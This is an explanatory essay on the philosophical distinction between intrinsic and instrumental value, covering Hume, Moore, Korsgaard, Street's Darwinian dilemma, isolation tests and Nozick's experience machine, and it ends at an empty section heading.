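# Intrinsic and Instrumental Values, and How an Agent Could Learn Which of Its Values Are Intrinsic

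## What is the difference between intrinsic and instrumental value?

People value some things for their own sake and other things only for what they lead to. Philosophers call the first kind of value intrinsic and the second instrumental. They have used this distinction in ethics since ancient Greece. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), many theories judge an action at least partly by the intrinsic value of its consequences.

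An ordinary chain of reasons illustrates the difference. Suppose a nurse takes extra shifts to earn money. She wants the money for a house with a spare room, and she wants the spare room so that her sister and her friends can come and stay. If you ask what she wants their company for, she may well be puzzled. She might answer that she gets low when she is alone, but then you can ask what is so bad about feeling low. Sooner or later she can't name any further purpose.

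Hume asked the same kind of question in the eighteenth century, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. A man exercises to keep his health, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no reason why he hates pain. He may also want health because it lets him work, work because it brings money, and money because it is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thought it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that. He concluded that every such chain of reasons must end in something people want for its own sake, though some later philosophers dispute this. The chain ends only at something whose goodness doesn't come from the goodness of something else. People may stop giving reasons before that point because they are bored or have never thought further.

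Intrinsic value is the value that something has, or that an agent gives it, for its own sake. Instrumental value is the value that something has, or is given, only because of what it leads to. (An agent is anything that acts on preferences, such as a person or an animal.) Some writers use "terminal value", "final value" or "end" for intrinsic value. Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, suggests thinking about money under hyperinflation. Most people would stop caring about money once it could buy nothing. But it would be odd to ask someone what they got out of a wonderfully enjoyable experience.

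The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, puts the difference into a small model of a decision. A man's sister has pneumonia, and he can give her penicillin or withhold it. Each outcome has a utility, U, a number for how much he wants it, and each action makes each outcome more or less probable. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome),

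where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Let U be 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies, and let her chance of living be 0.9 with the drug and 0.3 without it. Giving the drug scores 0.9, withholding it scores 0.3, and he gives it. Suppose he then comes to believe that the drug would cut her chance to 0.1. He withholds it, although he wants her to live exactly as much as before. His wish that she live is part of U, and that is where intrinsic values belong in the model. The drug has no entry there. Its value comes from the probabilities together with the value of her life, and it changes when his beliefs do.

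Something that usually has instrumental value can also lack it in a particular case. Getting into the car normally helps you get to the supermarket, but Yudkowsky points out that nobody would get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel.

A thing can have both intrinsic and instrumental value. In Plato's *The Republic Book II*, Glaucon describes goods such as knowledge, sight and health, which people want both for themselves and for their results. He contrasts them with exercise, medical treatment and money-making, which nobody would choose except for their results. Socrates places justice among the goods that people want for both reasons. Sight is perhaps the clearest case. It helps a person cross the road safely, but most people would still want to see even if a perfect guide could get them across. The nurse's job may be similar. If she won the lottery, she would drop the extra shifts,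 but she might keep nursing. For things like these, asking how much of their value would remain without the results is more useful than asking which kind of value they have.

### What is valuable and what an agent values

The word "value" can mean either the worth of a thing or the attitude of someone who cares about it. The two can easily differ, as Langton shows with several examples in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*. Penicillin could cure infections for millennia before anyone knew it, so it had instrumental value even when nobody valued it. A miser values money for its own sake, though its value is instrumental. A schemer treats a person who has intrinsic value as a mere tool. A child loves a tattered teddy bear for its own sake, though in Langton's view the bear has no value at all.

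Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a thing's value depends on people's attitudes toward it. Thomas Hobbes thought that for a thing to be good is for somebody to desire it. G. E. Moore, whose work at the start of the twentieth century set the terms of the modern debate, thought that a thing could be good whether or not anyone cared about it. Even someone who agrees with Hobbes has to accept that penicillin was valuable before it was discovered, because sick people wanted to get well and didn't know what would cure them. On either view, we describe a person when we say she values something for its own sake, but we make a claim about the thing itself when we say it is worth valuing that way.

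### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Korsgaard (1996), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, argued that the usual pairing of "intrinsic" with "instrumental" takes one half from each of two separate distinctions. The first is whether people value a thing as an end, for its own sake, or as a means, for the sake of something else. The second is whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself, which she calls intrinsic goodness, or from some other source, which she calls extrinsic goodness. Moore had treated the two distinctions as one, and his isolation test, which asks whether a thing would still be good if it existed entirely alone, relies on doing so.

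The best-known example of something that may be valuable as an end because of its relation to other things is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Shelly Kagan discusses it in a passage that Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* quotes at length. Another pen from the same maker might have had an identical nib and written just as well. Yet Kagan suggests that we could reasonably value Lincoln's pen for its own sake, long after people stopped writing with it, and that the world would lose something of value if it were destroyed. If he is right, the pen is valuable as an end because of its history, which is a relation to a man and an event. Korsgaard's example is a mink coat, which people who want one would not exchange for a warmer plastic parka. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) adds a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

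They also find Korsgaard's use of a value's "source" ambiguous. Chess has legal moves because of human conventions, but a particular move is legal because of the position on the board. Similarly, human desires might be what makes anything valuable, and a thing could still owe its value to its own features, the ones people desire it for. A value can therefore depend on somebody's desire without being extrinsic. The pen is a harder case for Moore, because people prize it for its relation to Lincoln.

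Tucker thinks that the examples still fail. On Kagan's account, the pen matters because of the good it helped bring about, so its value comes from the value of something else and is not value for its own sake. Tucker calls it sentimental value, a thing's capacity to stir the feelings of particular people. He also objects that defenders of the examples infer that a thing is valuable from the fact that people value it. Langton's example of a husband who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage supports Tucker. The husband does not value the ring merely as a means, because he is not (or not only) after its effects, but he does not value it for its own sake either. So showing that something is more than a means does not show that it is an end.

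Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen offer a partial answer, which is that a wish to be connected with Diana may have caused somebody to prize the dress without being what they now prize it for. That seems right, but the example then depends on the individual collector. If he would lose interest in Lincoln's pen if he stopped caring about emancipation, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that he is like the husband with the ring. If he would go on treasuring it anyway, he probably values it for its own sake, whether or not his judgement is sound. Tucker's argument is about what is valuable, and it doesn't rule out that possibility.

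Philosophers use the word "intrinsic" differently. Some, including Kagan according to Tucker, use it for the value a thing has as an end. Korsgaard and others call that "final" value and reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends on a thing's own features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that "final" is probably the better word but keeps "intrinsic" because of tradition. From here on, this report also uses "intrinsic value" to mean value for its own sake, whatever the source of that value.

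### Strength, price and enjoyment

How strongly a person values something doesn't determine whether they value it intrinsically. A diabetic may want insulin more than almost anything else, but would have no use for it once cured. The same person may value ten minutes of sunshine for its own sake, but give it up without regret to answer the phone.

You can value something for its own sake and still be willing to trade it. When intrinsic values conflict, Greenberg advises asking how much of one you would give up for how much of the other. In Yudkowsky's more drastic example, if saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, he would cry for a while and withhold the penicillin. He would still value her life for its own sake, but other things would have outweighed it.

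Part of the confusion goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that rational beings have a dignity or intrinsic value "above all price". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Kant had a different concept in mind. If each rational being had infinite intrinsic value in the ordinary sense, our world would be the best of all possible worlds simply because it contains some, and Kant denied that it was. He was more plausibly writing about how we ought to behave towards rational beings.

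The psychological term "intrinsic motivation" is more easily confused with intrinsic value, because its standard definition also uses the words "for their own sake". Ryan and Deci (2020), in *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective*, apply the term to activities that people do out of interest and enjoyment, such as play and exploration. They class all other motivation as extrinsic, including the motivation for activities that people fully endorse as worthwhile but don't enjoy. In *Students’ motivation, study-effort and perceptions of teachers’ goals*, students answered a questionnaire about whether a learning activity was enjoyable, useful and important. Only the item about enjoyment concerns intrinsic motivation by Ryan and Deci's definitions.

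A son who sits up with his dying father may hate every hour of it and have no further purpose in being there. A philosopher would say that he values being there intrinsically, but a psychologist who followed Ryan and Deci would class his motivation as extrinsic. People can also be intrinsically motivated to do things they don't value intrinsically. Someone who does crosswords for fun is intrinsically motivated, but if she would happily swap them for a pill that produced the same fun, she values the fun for its own sake, not the crosswords. Greenberg similarly notes that most people like watching kittens play with yarn, but hardly anyone wants to fill the universe with such kittens.

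### Classification and correctness

The question of classification is which things an agent values for their own sake. This question is about the agent, and Greenberg treats the answer as an empirical fact about a person's brain. The question of correctness is whether those things are worth valuing for their own sake, which concerns the things themselves.

It is hard to tell whether a value is intrinsic or instrumental. Yudkowsky points out that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel different in the way that sight feels different from sound, and a person who wants to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that they want it for the sake of something else. Greenberg has heard people explain that they cultivate friendships because friends help them to improve the world, and he does not believe them. Mistakes can have serious consequences. He imagines someone who goes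 into finance because they associate money with autonomy, works extremely hard for thirty years, and then realises that they gave up their autonomy in the process.

Greenberg also surveyed people on 60 possible intrinsic values. In his US sample, 74% of people reported their own happiness as one, and 60% reported humans being kind to each other. He advises treating these figures with great caution because intrinsic values are so hard to measure. Even perfect figures would show only what people value for its own sake, not whether they are right to value it that way.

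Some philosophers doubt that a person can be wrong about what to want for its own sake. Hume held that reason can never account for ultimate ends, which appeal directly to human feeling. On a view like his, the nurse could be mistaken in thinking that she wants company for its own sake, but it is less clear how she could be mistaken in wanting it that way. Those who think she could be must also say what kind of value they mean. For example, one can accept that a villain's good health is good for the villain and still deny that it is a good thing.

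An agent can know whether it values something for its own sake without knowing whether that thing is worth valuing for its own sake, and the reverse is also possible. A miser who has thought hard about his gold may know that he would keep it even if no shop would ever accept it again and nobody would ever see it. He is sure that he values it for its own sake, but he can't tell whether it is foolish to do so. A graduate student who has spent eight years working towards a professorship might have the opposite problem. She is certain, and has good arguments, that understanding the world is worth having for its own sake. But she doesn't know whether she wants the understanding for itself or only for the title and respect it will bring her, and her arguments about the worth of understanding don't help her find out.

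## Why does reality seem to give no feedback on intrinsic values?

If the miser wanted his gold in order to buy a farm, he could find out whether he was making a mistake by trying to buy one. If nobody would sell him a farm for gold, he would have a reason to stop hoarding it. But he wants the gold for its own sake. He doesn't expect it to lead to anything, so it is hard to think of an event that would count against his wanting it.

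Here is the problem as a short argument:

1. Someone who values a thing instrumentally relies on a causal claim, namely that the thing leads to something else.
2. Causal claims make predictions, and observation can show that a prediction is false.
3. Someone who values a thing intrinsically relies on no causal claim.
4. So no observation can count against an intrinsic value.

*Terminal vs instrumental*, an article on the website LessWrong, pictures reality as an enormous web of causes and effects, in which only an event's instrumental value depends on what comes later. You can therefore check whether something was useful by waiting to see what follows, but waiting won't tell you whether it was worth having for its own sake. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, raise the same difficulty as a puzzle. An agent could pursue any values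 at all, whatever the world around it is like, so where could evidence about values come from? (Their own answer is that it comes from feelings of reward.)

### The penicillin example

The man in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* whose sister has pneumonia illustrates the argument. Suppose he values her survival at 100 and her death at 0, and that her chance of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.2 without it. Giving her the drug has an expected value of 90, and withholding it 20. Then he learns that she is dangerously allergic to it. Her chance of living with the drug falls to 0.05, so giving it has an expected value of only 5, and he withholds it. Any news that lowered her chance with the drug below 0.2 would have changed his decision in the same way.

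The 100 never moved. If E stands for whatever he has just learned, the formula for expected utility becomes

EU(action | E) = Σ P(outcome | action, E) × U(outcome),

and E appears in the probabilities but not in the utilities.

An old enemy of the sister might want her dead for its own sake, valuing her survival at −100. Before the news, giving her penicillin scores −90 for him and withholding it scores −20, so he would withhold it. After the news, the scores are −5 and −20, so he would give it to her. The brother and the enemy believe the same facts, and both reason correctly. News of the allergy changes what each should do to get what he wants, but it gives neither a reason to want something else. If she took the drug and died, both men would learn something about penicillin, but they still wouldn't have a reason to change what they want.

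This model illustrates the no-feedback argument but can't prove it, because Yudkowsky assumes a fixed utility function. The model leaves open whether anything could give the brother a reason to change the 100. Philosophers debated this kind of question long before utility was formalized.

### Can a desire be mistaken?

Hume gave the classic reason for thinking that reality can't give feedback on intrinsic values. He held that an idea is true when it agrees with the thing it copies. A passion, his word for desires as well as emotions, doesn't copy anything, so it can't be false. He wrote that his being angry no more referred to another object than his being thirsty, or sick, or "more than five foot high" did.

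Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or leads us to choose means that won't achieve our end. Even then, he thought the fault lies in the belief. If you want a piece of fruit because you think it is delicious, and somebody convinces you that it isn't, you stop wanting it. But if a preference involves no false belief, he thought it was not contrary to reason, even if it was a preference for "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

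Smith (1988), in *Reason and Desire*, illustrates Hume's view with a man who wants a gin and tonic and drinks from a glass that contains gin and petrol. We would say he shouldn't want to drink it, but only because he has a false belief about what is in the glass. Smith thinks Hume's account is too austere. Suppose a man wants to buy a Picasso, correctly believes that the painting in front of him is one, and has no desire to buy that painting. Even if nothing is wrong with his beliefs, he seems irrational unless some other desire stands in the way. This corrects Hume's account but provides no feedback on ends, since it gives no ground for criticising the wish to own a Picasso.

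Hume also complained that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. If they don't follow, no number of observations can settle by themselves whether an end is worth having. Observations can still give you reasons to act when combined with values you already hold. If you already think it is bad to cause pain, learning that lobsters feel pain gives you a reason to stop boiling them alive.

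A story by the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe suggests why beliefs and desires might differ in this way. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record and desires are like the list. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". As Smith explains it, finding that a belief doesn't fit the world gives us grounds to change the belief, but finding that the world doesn't fit a goal gives us grounds to change the world. When the sister gets worse, her brother has a reason to call a doctor but no reason to stop wanting her to live.

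Smith later tried to make the idea more precise by suggesting that a belief tends to disappear when you have a perception that contradicts it, while a desire tends to endure. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, describe several cases that don't seem to fit this account. A driver on a hot, dry road sees what look like puddles but still believes that the road is dry. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but her desire for them to win disappears when they start to lose.

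Sue's desire behaves much as a belief should, but losing probably gave her no reason to think she had been wrong to want a win. It just made her stop wanting one, as a change of mood might have, and an observation is feedback only if it gives her a reason. Sobel and Copp's cases are a serious problem for defining belief and desire by their direction of fit. But the no-feedback argument relies only on the much weaker claim that a desire isn't mistaken merely because the world fails to match it, and Sue's case doesn't refute that claim.

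### Ends that presuppose facts

A value can rest on an assumed fact even if it makes no prediction. Suppose a collector treasures a pen for its own sake, because of what he believes Lincoln signed with it, and a historian then shows him that a forger made it in 1920. The collector never expected the pen to do anything for him, but he now has an excellent reason to stop treasuring it.

Hume would have attributed this to a false belief. A defender of the no-feedback argument can add that the collector's real end was to preserve relics of emancipation, and that he has only learned that this pen isn't one. That seems a fair description of the collector, who can look for a genuine relic. It is less convincing for a monk who has spent his life trying to do God's will for its own sake and comes to believe there is no God. We could insist that he still has the end of doing God's will if there is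 a God. No discovery could count against that end, but only because it no longer gives him anything to do.

So the argument supports only a weaker conclusion. If you value something for its own sake, learning that it leads to nothing else you value gives you no reason to stop valuing it, but learning that it doesn't exist, or isn't what you thought it was, may give you a very good reason.

### Facts about the agent

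The argument is also much weaker about classification than about correctness. Whether the nurse values company for its own sake is a fact about her that has consequences. If she does, she should still want to see her friends in weeks when their visits do nothing for her mood. If she loses all interest in them in those weeks, she was probably wrong to think she valued company for its own sake.

People often talk as if they have made discoveries like this, saying that they thought they wanted something until they tried it, or that a goal they chased for years now looks more like a social script than a value of their own. Wentworth and Lorell take this way of talking as strong evidence that we have beliefs about our values and revise those beliefs as we do others. Yudkowsky also thinks that we don't know our own values, but he is more pessimistic about learning them. He thinks we can do so only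 through "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology", since we probably don't store the full history of how we came to have our values. Evidence about which values are intrinsic may therefore be poor, but the no-feedback argument doesn't show that there can't be any.

None of this helps the miser, who already knows what he values and wants to know whether it is worth valuing. In *Ethics and observation* (1977), Gilbert Harman discussed a closely related problem, whether we can test moral principles as we test scientific ones. He thought the resemblance to science was misleading, although particular cases can seem to confirm a moral principle. For example, the case of a doctor who can save either five accident victims or a sixth who is much worse off seems to confirm that it is better for five people to live and one to die than the other way round. When a physicist sees a vapour trail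 in a cloud chamber, we need a real proton to explain why she saw it. But when someone sees hoodlums setting fire to a cat and immediately judges it wrong, we can explain his reaction by his upbringing and feelings, whether or not it really is wrong. In the same way, the miser's conviction that gold is worth having may be evidence only of his own upbringing and feelings.

Against this, McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, argues that moral principles may be testable after all if we give up the idea that evidence confirms only what explains it. There are good reasons to give it up. A falling barometer is evidence of rain to come, though the rain doesn't explain why the barometer fell. Harman therefore hasn't shown that there can be no evidence about what is worth wanting. But we trust barometers because we have often seen rain follow when they fall, and the miser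 has no similar record against which to check his convictions about ends. (The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks that the experience of attaining an end can provide the missing evidence.)

### Does evolution weed out bad ends?

Perhaps reality does give feedback on intrinsic values, since an animal that valued broken bones for their own sake would not survive long.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes a process that could support this objection. Living things must constantly maintain and repair themselves, and natural selection has eliminated those that did it badly. The survivors have what the psychologist Donald Campbell called "vicarious selectors", internal mechanisms that rule out a dangerous action before it can kill the organism. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have poisoned it. Selectors that evolved later tend to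 look further ahead. Pain makes you pull back from a thorn bush, but imagining the pain can keep you from stepping into it at all. Selectors sometimes fail, as when an animal eats a sweet but poisonous fruit. But natural selection, in Heylighen's words, "will ruthlessly weed out organisms that *systematically* make such mistakes". He also argues that knowledge and values evolved together, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs.

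If Heylighen is right, the values we inherited have survived a very long period of selection. But selection acts on lineages, so it doesn't teach an individual like the miser which values are wrong. An animal whose tastes lead it to eat poison dies without learning that its tastes were wrong, and animals with different tastes leave more offspring. The bitter berry does give the animal a warning, but only because the animal already dislikes bitterness. The animal can use that dislike to decide what to do with the berry, but gets no feedback on whether to dislike bitter things.

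Selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which is an odd standard for deciding what is worth wanting. A nun who devotes her life to prayer does badly by that standard, but it is hard to see why that should bother her unless she already thought having descendants was the point of living.

Selection also acts on the difference between an end and a means only when that difference changes behaviour. Yudkowsky points out that a creature that wanted only to spread its genes would still eat, as a means to that end, even if it didn't value food for its own sake. Likewise, a mother who loves her children for their own sakes will leave no more descendants than one who looks after hers equally well for the sake of having grandchildren. The loving mother is probably more reliable in practice, because she doesn't need to understand heredity to feed a crying baby, but that advantage is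 also a difference in behaviour.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

An individual animal learns nothing from selection, but people now know about selection, and that might give them a reason to doubt their values. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that this knowledge should worry realists, meaning people who think that some things are valuable independently of all our attitudes. Moore was a realist in this sense.

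Street begins with how natural selection influenced what people value. People in nearly every culture think that they have reason to stay alive and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Few believe the opposite, and creatures that did would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have fed or groomed them. Street thinks that selection worked on simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than on whole moral judgements, such as the judgement that one ought to return favours. These tendencies then shaped our judgements. She says her argument applies only if this evolutionary story, which she admits is speculative, is roughly right.

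Realists then have to explain how selection's influence on our values is related to the independent truths they believe in. If there is no relation, Street says, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might get there, but only by luck. A realist may answer that people have spent thousands of years reflecting on their values, and that reflection can correct the distortion. Street replies that when we reflect, we always judge some of our values by others, so if selection has distorted all of them, the values we use to make corrections are distorted too.

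Realists can say instead that evolution led us towards the truth, because ancestors who could recognise what was really valuable did better. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is bad science. Noticing a fire helps because fire burns, but it is much harder to see how failing to notice a truth about value could have hurt anybody. A simpler explanation is that creatures who felt they should look after their young did so, and therefore had more surviving offspring. On this account the feeling works rather like the reflex that pulls your hand off a hot surface, and it would have been just as useful if it were false. The simpler explanation also covers tendencies that many of us reject on reflection, such as caring less about people outside our own group. The tracking account can't explain those as responses to truths about value.

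Artiga (2015) disagrees, arguing in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* that the three main objections to a tracking relation are all flawed. If he is right, realists can escape the dilemma. But even if evolution tends to get values right, that gives the miser little evidence that he is right to value gold.

Pain looks like the realist's best example, since agony seems bad whatever anyone's attitudes are. Street answers with patients who report, after certain drugs or operations, that they feel the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If pain is only the sensation, it is hard to see why it would be bad for someone who doesn't mind it, or who has even come to enjoy it. If minding the sensation is part of pain, then the badness of pain depends on an attitude. A realist could probably accept this without giving up much. Pain might be bad because the sufferer dislikes it, and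 still be bad whether or not she or anyone else judges it to be.

Street's argument is a kind of counterexample to the claim that no observation can count against an intrinsic value. If she is right, a realist who learns where his values came from has a reason to be less confident in them, even though they imply no predictions. But that reason applies to nearly all of his values at once, so it can't help him decide which to keep.

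She concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable ultimately depends on the attitudes of valuers. If so, it is unsurprising that we value many things that helped our ancestors survive. People can still be mistaken about what is valuable. On one version of this view, a person's judgement is mistaken if they would give it up in "reflective equilibrium", the state they would reach by testing all their judgements against one another and against the facts. Someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would abandon that opinion after such scrutiny. For the miser, the question becomes whether his love of gold would survive comparison with everything else he cares about, which is a fact about him that he could at least begin to investigate.

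## Can an agent tell by imagining the consequences away?

People who wonder whether they value something for its own sake usually imagine it without its usual consequences and see whether they still care about it. The miser has never lived in a world where gold buys nothing, so if he is sure he would keep his gold there, it is because he has imagined such a world and found that he still wanted the gold. Philosophers have used this method to decide what is good as well as what somebody values.

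### Moore's isolation test

In Moore's version, you take something that might be intrinsically good, such as pleasure, and imagine it existing "in absolute isolation", with nothing before it, after it or beside it. Then you ask whether it is good that it exists. If it is, its goodness can't come from anything else, because nothing else exists. Someone who applied this test to every candidate and decided that only pleasure would be good in isolation, and only pain bad, would be a hedonist.

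Moore thought that nobody thinking clearly could reach that conclusion. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, compares two worlds. One contains only pleasure, without knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty or moral qualities. The other contains all of these and slightly less pleasure. A hedonist has to say that the first world is better, which Moore found absurd. Many readers will agree, but some may be picturing the first world as dull or lonely, although nobody in it is bored or lonely.

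One objection to the test is that many goods can't exist alone. A friendship needs two friends, and knowledge needs somebody who knows and something to know. Lincoln's pen could exist alone, but then nobody would have signed anything with it, so it would fail the test even if people are right to treasure it for its own sake.

Roderick Chisholm tried to repair the test in 1978 by imagining away only the other things that have value, rather than everything else. Roughly, he proposed that a state of affairs is intrinsically good if its goodness could be all the goodness in the world. The two friends can then exist, and so can a planet for them to live on, as long as nothing but their friendship is good. But some goods seem always to bring others with them. You can share in your daughter's happiness only if she is happy, and her happiness is good too, so the goodness of your sharing in it could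 never be all the goodness there is. Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee soon showed that the details of Chisholm's proposal didn't work.

Chisholm then replaced it with a version about attitudes. You consider a thing as such, ignoring its circumstances and consequences, and ask what attitude towards it would be fitting. The thing no longer has to exist alone, because you are only restricting your attention. But it is hard to know which attitude is fitting. Brand Blanshard objected to definitions of this kind, arguing that a thing is fitting to value for its own sake because it is good. If so, the miser can't find out whether gold is good by asking whether it is fitting to love gold, since he would already need to know whether it is good. A. C. Ewing replied that some ordinary feature of the thing, such as its being pleasant, makes an attitude fitting. That may answer the objection to the definition,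 but the miser still has to work out which features of gold, if any, make it fitting to love.

Classifying a value is easier than judging whether an attitude is fitting. The miser can think about his gold in itself, apart from what it could buy, and notice what attitude he has toward it without deciding whether he should have it.

### Coren's argument that we can't finish the test

The philosopher Daniel Coren proposes a test that removes less than Moore's. In *Testing for intrinsic value, for us as we are* (2023), he suggests imagining a thing without any of its good consequences and asking whether what remains is still good. The thing keeps its history and surroundings, so Lincoln's pen is still the one he used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. But Coren argues that ordinary people find even this test astonishingly difficult to complete. He thinks that, for people as they are, the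 conditions for imagining the consequences away interfere with the conditions for judging what is left.

In *Are Intrinsic Values Real?*, Ashley recounts Coren's example of a brisk daily walk, which keeps you fit, relieves stress, gives you space to think and makes you feel good. If you imagine all of that away, you are left with something like a robot moving its legs, and Coren finds he can no longer make sense of asking whether it is good. If you put some of the good feeling back, you can judge the walk again, but then you haven't removed all the consequences.

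Ashley concludes that walking has no intrinsic value. That doesn't follow, because a value can exist even if we can't detect it, just as soup still has flavour when someone with a heavy cold can't taste it. Coren concludes only that we have good reason to think we can't verify whether particular things are intrinsically good. Ashley also objects that the argument is somewhat circular, because it takes a human being to perceive that what remains can't be evaluated. This objection seems weak, because people can notice that they can't evaluate something.

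A better objection is that the result depends on what counts as a consequence. If the enjoyment of a walk is one of its effects, then imagining the effects away removes nearly everything anyone could like about it. But if the enjoyment is part of the walk, it stays, and judging the walk poses no special difficulty. Coren's problem also seems much less serious for experiences than for activities. Suppose a woman with five minutes to live listens to a song she loves. She won't live to benefit from it later, so we have hardly any consequences to imagine away, and most people would still say it was good that she heard it. Coren might answer that we are unknowingly counting the comfort it gave her, but that comfort is also part of those five minutes.

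Coren's conclusion is about correctness, or what is good. Part of his difficulty also applies to classification, because a woman who wants to know whether she values walking for its own sake has to imagine it without its effects. But she only has to decide whether she would still care about what remains, not whether it is good. She can also begin by removing one effect at a time. If she wouldn't care at all about a walk that didn't keep her fit, she values walking only for fitness, and she has learned this without having to picture the robot.

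Imagining consequences away is better at showing that a value is instrumental than at showing that it is intrinsic. Suppose she would still want to walk if it did nothing for her fitness, because she likes the time to think. She would also want to walk if she got no thinking done, because it keeps her fit. Since either benefit is enough, removing them one at a time could leave her believing that she values walking for its own sake when she doesn't. To rule that out, she has to remove all the benefits together, which Coren thinks people can't do.

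### Greenberg's everyday version

Greenberg and Ace (2023), in *Valuism*, suggest an everyday version in which you ask whether you would still value a thing if it brought no other positive consequences. For example, you probably wouldn't value a pile of "food" with no nutritional value, no pleasant taste or smell and no beauty, if nobody else wanted it either.

The question needs care even in easy cases. Banknotes made worthless by hyperinflation still burn, so Greenberg and Ace ask the reader to imagine money that buys nothing, can't be burned for warmth and brings no power, prestige or good feelings. In an earlier talk, Greenberg warned about a pile of gold coins. You might remember to rule out buying a pirate ship with it, or making yourself king, but still be quietly assuming that you could melt it down into a statue of yourself. Then you would think you valued the gold for its own sake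 when you really wanted the statue. The miser could be making this kind of mistake. (Psychologists can avoid it by making a result worthless in fact, as they have done in experiments with animals.)

Greenberg and Ace describe two people who realise on reflection that they were wrong about what they value intrinsically. Althea thought she valued freedom for its own sake, but realises that she wouldn't value it if free people were no happier. Brian thought the same about being married, but later decides that he values loving and being loved, and that marriage is a symbol of this. Althea's case is clearer, because Brian's marriage is like the wedding ring in Langton's example, a symbol of love rather than a means of getting it. Brian has learned that he doesn't value marriage for its own sake, but this doesn't show that he values it for its effects.

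People can also answer a different question from the one they meant to ask. Greenberg and Ace point out that a friend's argument might convince you that destroying plants is bad, while you still feel indifferent to the thought of it. You would then believe that the plants matter without valuing them. You can also want something without valuing it, as a nun may feel strong sexual desire but place no value on sex. Greenberg adds that our brains are noisy and that an answer might depend on what you had for breakfast, so he advises waiting before you make a large decision based on it.

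### What people report

Greenberg's organisation, Clearer Thinking, built a test around this question, and 2,106 people finished it. After learning what intrinsic values are, they rated 92 possible ones. A rating of −1 meant they didn't value the thing, 0 meant they valued it only for what it causes, and 1 to 5 meant it was an intrinsic value, from slightly to incredibly important. Greenberg and Ace say that most people have more than one intrinsic value, and that almost everyone has some that aren't just about themselves.

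Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023) also describes a study of which answers best predict the group a person belongs to. Among people in the United States, wanting God to be pleased with them was the best predictor of being conservative, and wanting animals to be happy was the best predictor of being liberal. The most common values, such as one's own happiness, predicted little because they were widespread in every group.

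Answers like these are good evidence of what people say about their values after a short explanation. They are weaker evidence of which values are intrinsic, because each person has to imagine the consequences away alone, 92 times, and nobody can check whether they did it properly. The scale could also lead people to report more intrinsic values than they have. Suppose someone thinks it is extremely important that criminals are punished, but only because punishment deters other people. The correct answer is 0, the same as for someone who thinks punishment is slightly useful. To convey how much punishment matters to them, they have to choose a higher number, which labels it an intrinsic value.

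A report can still be useful as a prediction. If Althea had given freedom a 4, she would have been predicting that she'd still care about people's freedom even if it made them no happier. She could then test this prediction by looking at how she feels about actual people whom freedom makes no happier, instead of imagining them.

### The experience machine

Clearer Thinking gives the example of Jordan, who practises the violin a lot, ultimately for happiness and inner peace. If these are all Jordan wants from the violin, a machine that produced the same feelings without a violin should do just as well.

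Robert Nozick imagined a machine of this kind in 1974. While you floated in a tank, electrodes attached to your brain would make it seem that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a later version in which you would not remember plugging in, and everyone else could have a machine too, so you needn't stay out to help them. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life, and expected most people to refuse. Moore's test keeps the friendship and removes whatever follows from it. Nozick reverses this by removing the friend and keeping the feelings that friendship gives you.

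Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, set out and criticise the usual inference from people's answers. Most reasonable people say they prefer reality even when asked to ignore their responsibilities to others, and the best explanation is supposed to be that reality matters to them intrinsically. This conclusion only classifies how people value reality. An argument against hedonism also needs the claim that reality matters to so many people because it really is valuable.

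Most people refuse Nozick's offer. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 out of 79 first-year students chose reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Philosophers don't seem any better at sticking to the story. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality ignored part of the story or added something to it, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who did.

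Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, offers the explanation that we judge an unfamiliar situation partly by unconsciously matching it to the most similar things we have experienced. A perfect machine reminds us of real machines, which crash, and being told that this one won't crash doesn't undo the feeling that it might. We can't observe the matching, so we can't tell how much it has influenced us. If this is right, it gives Coren some support, because the consequences we have agreed to leave out may still affect our judgement.

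### Changing the starting point

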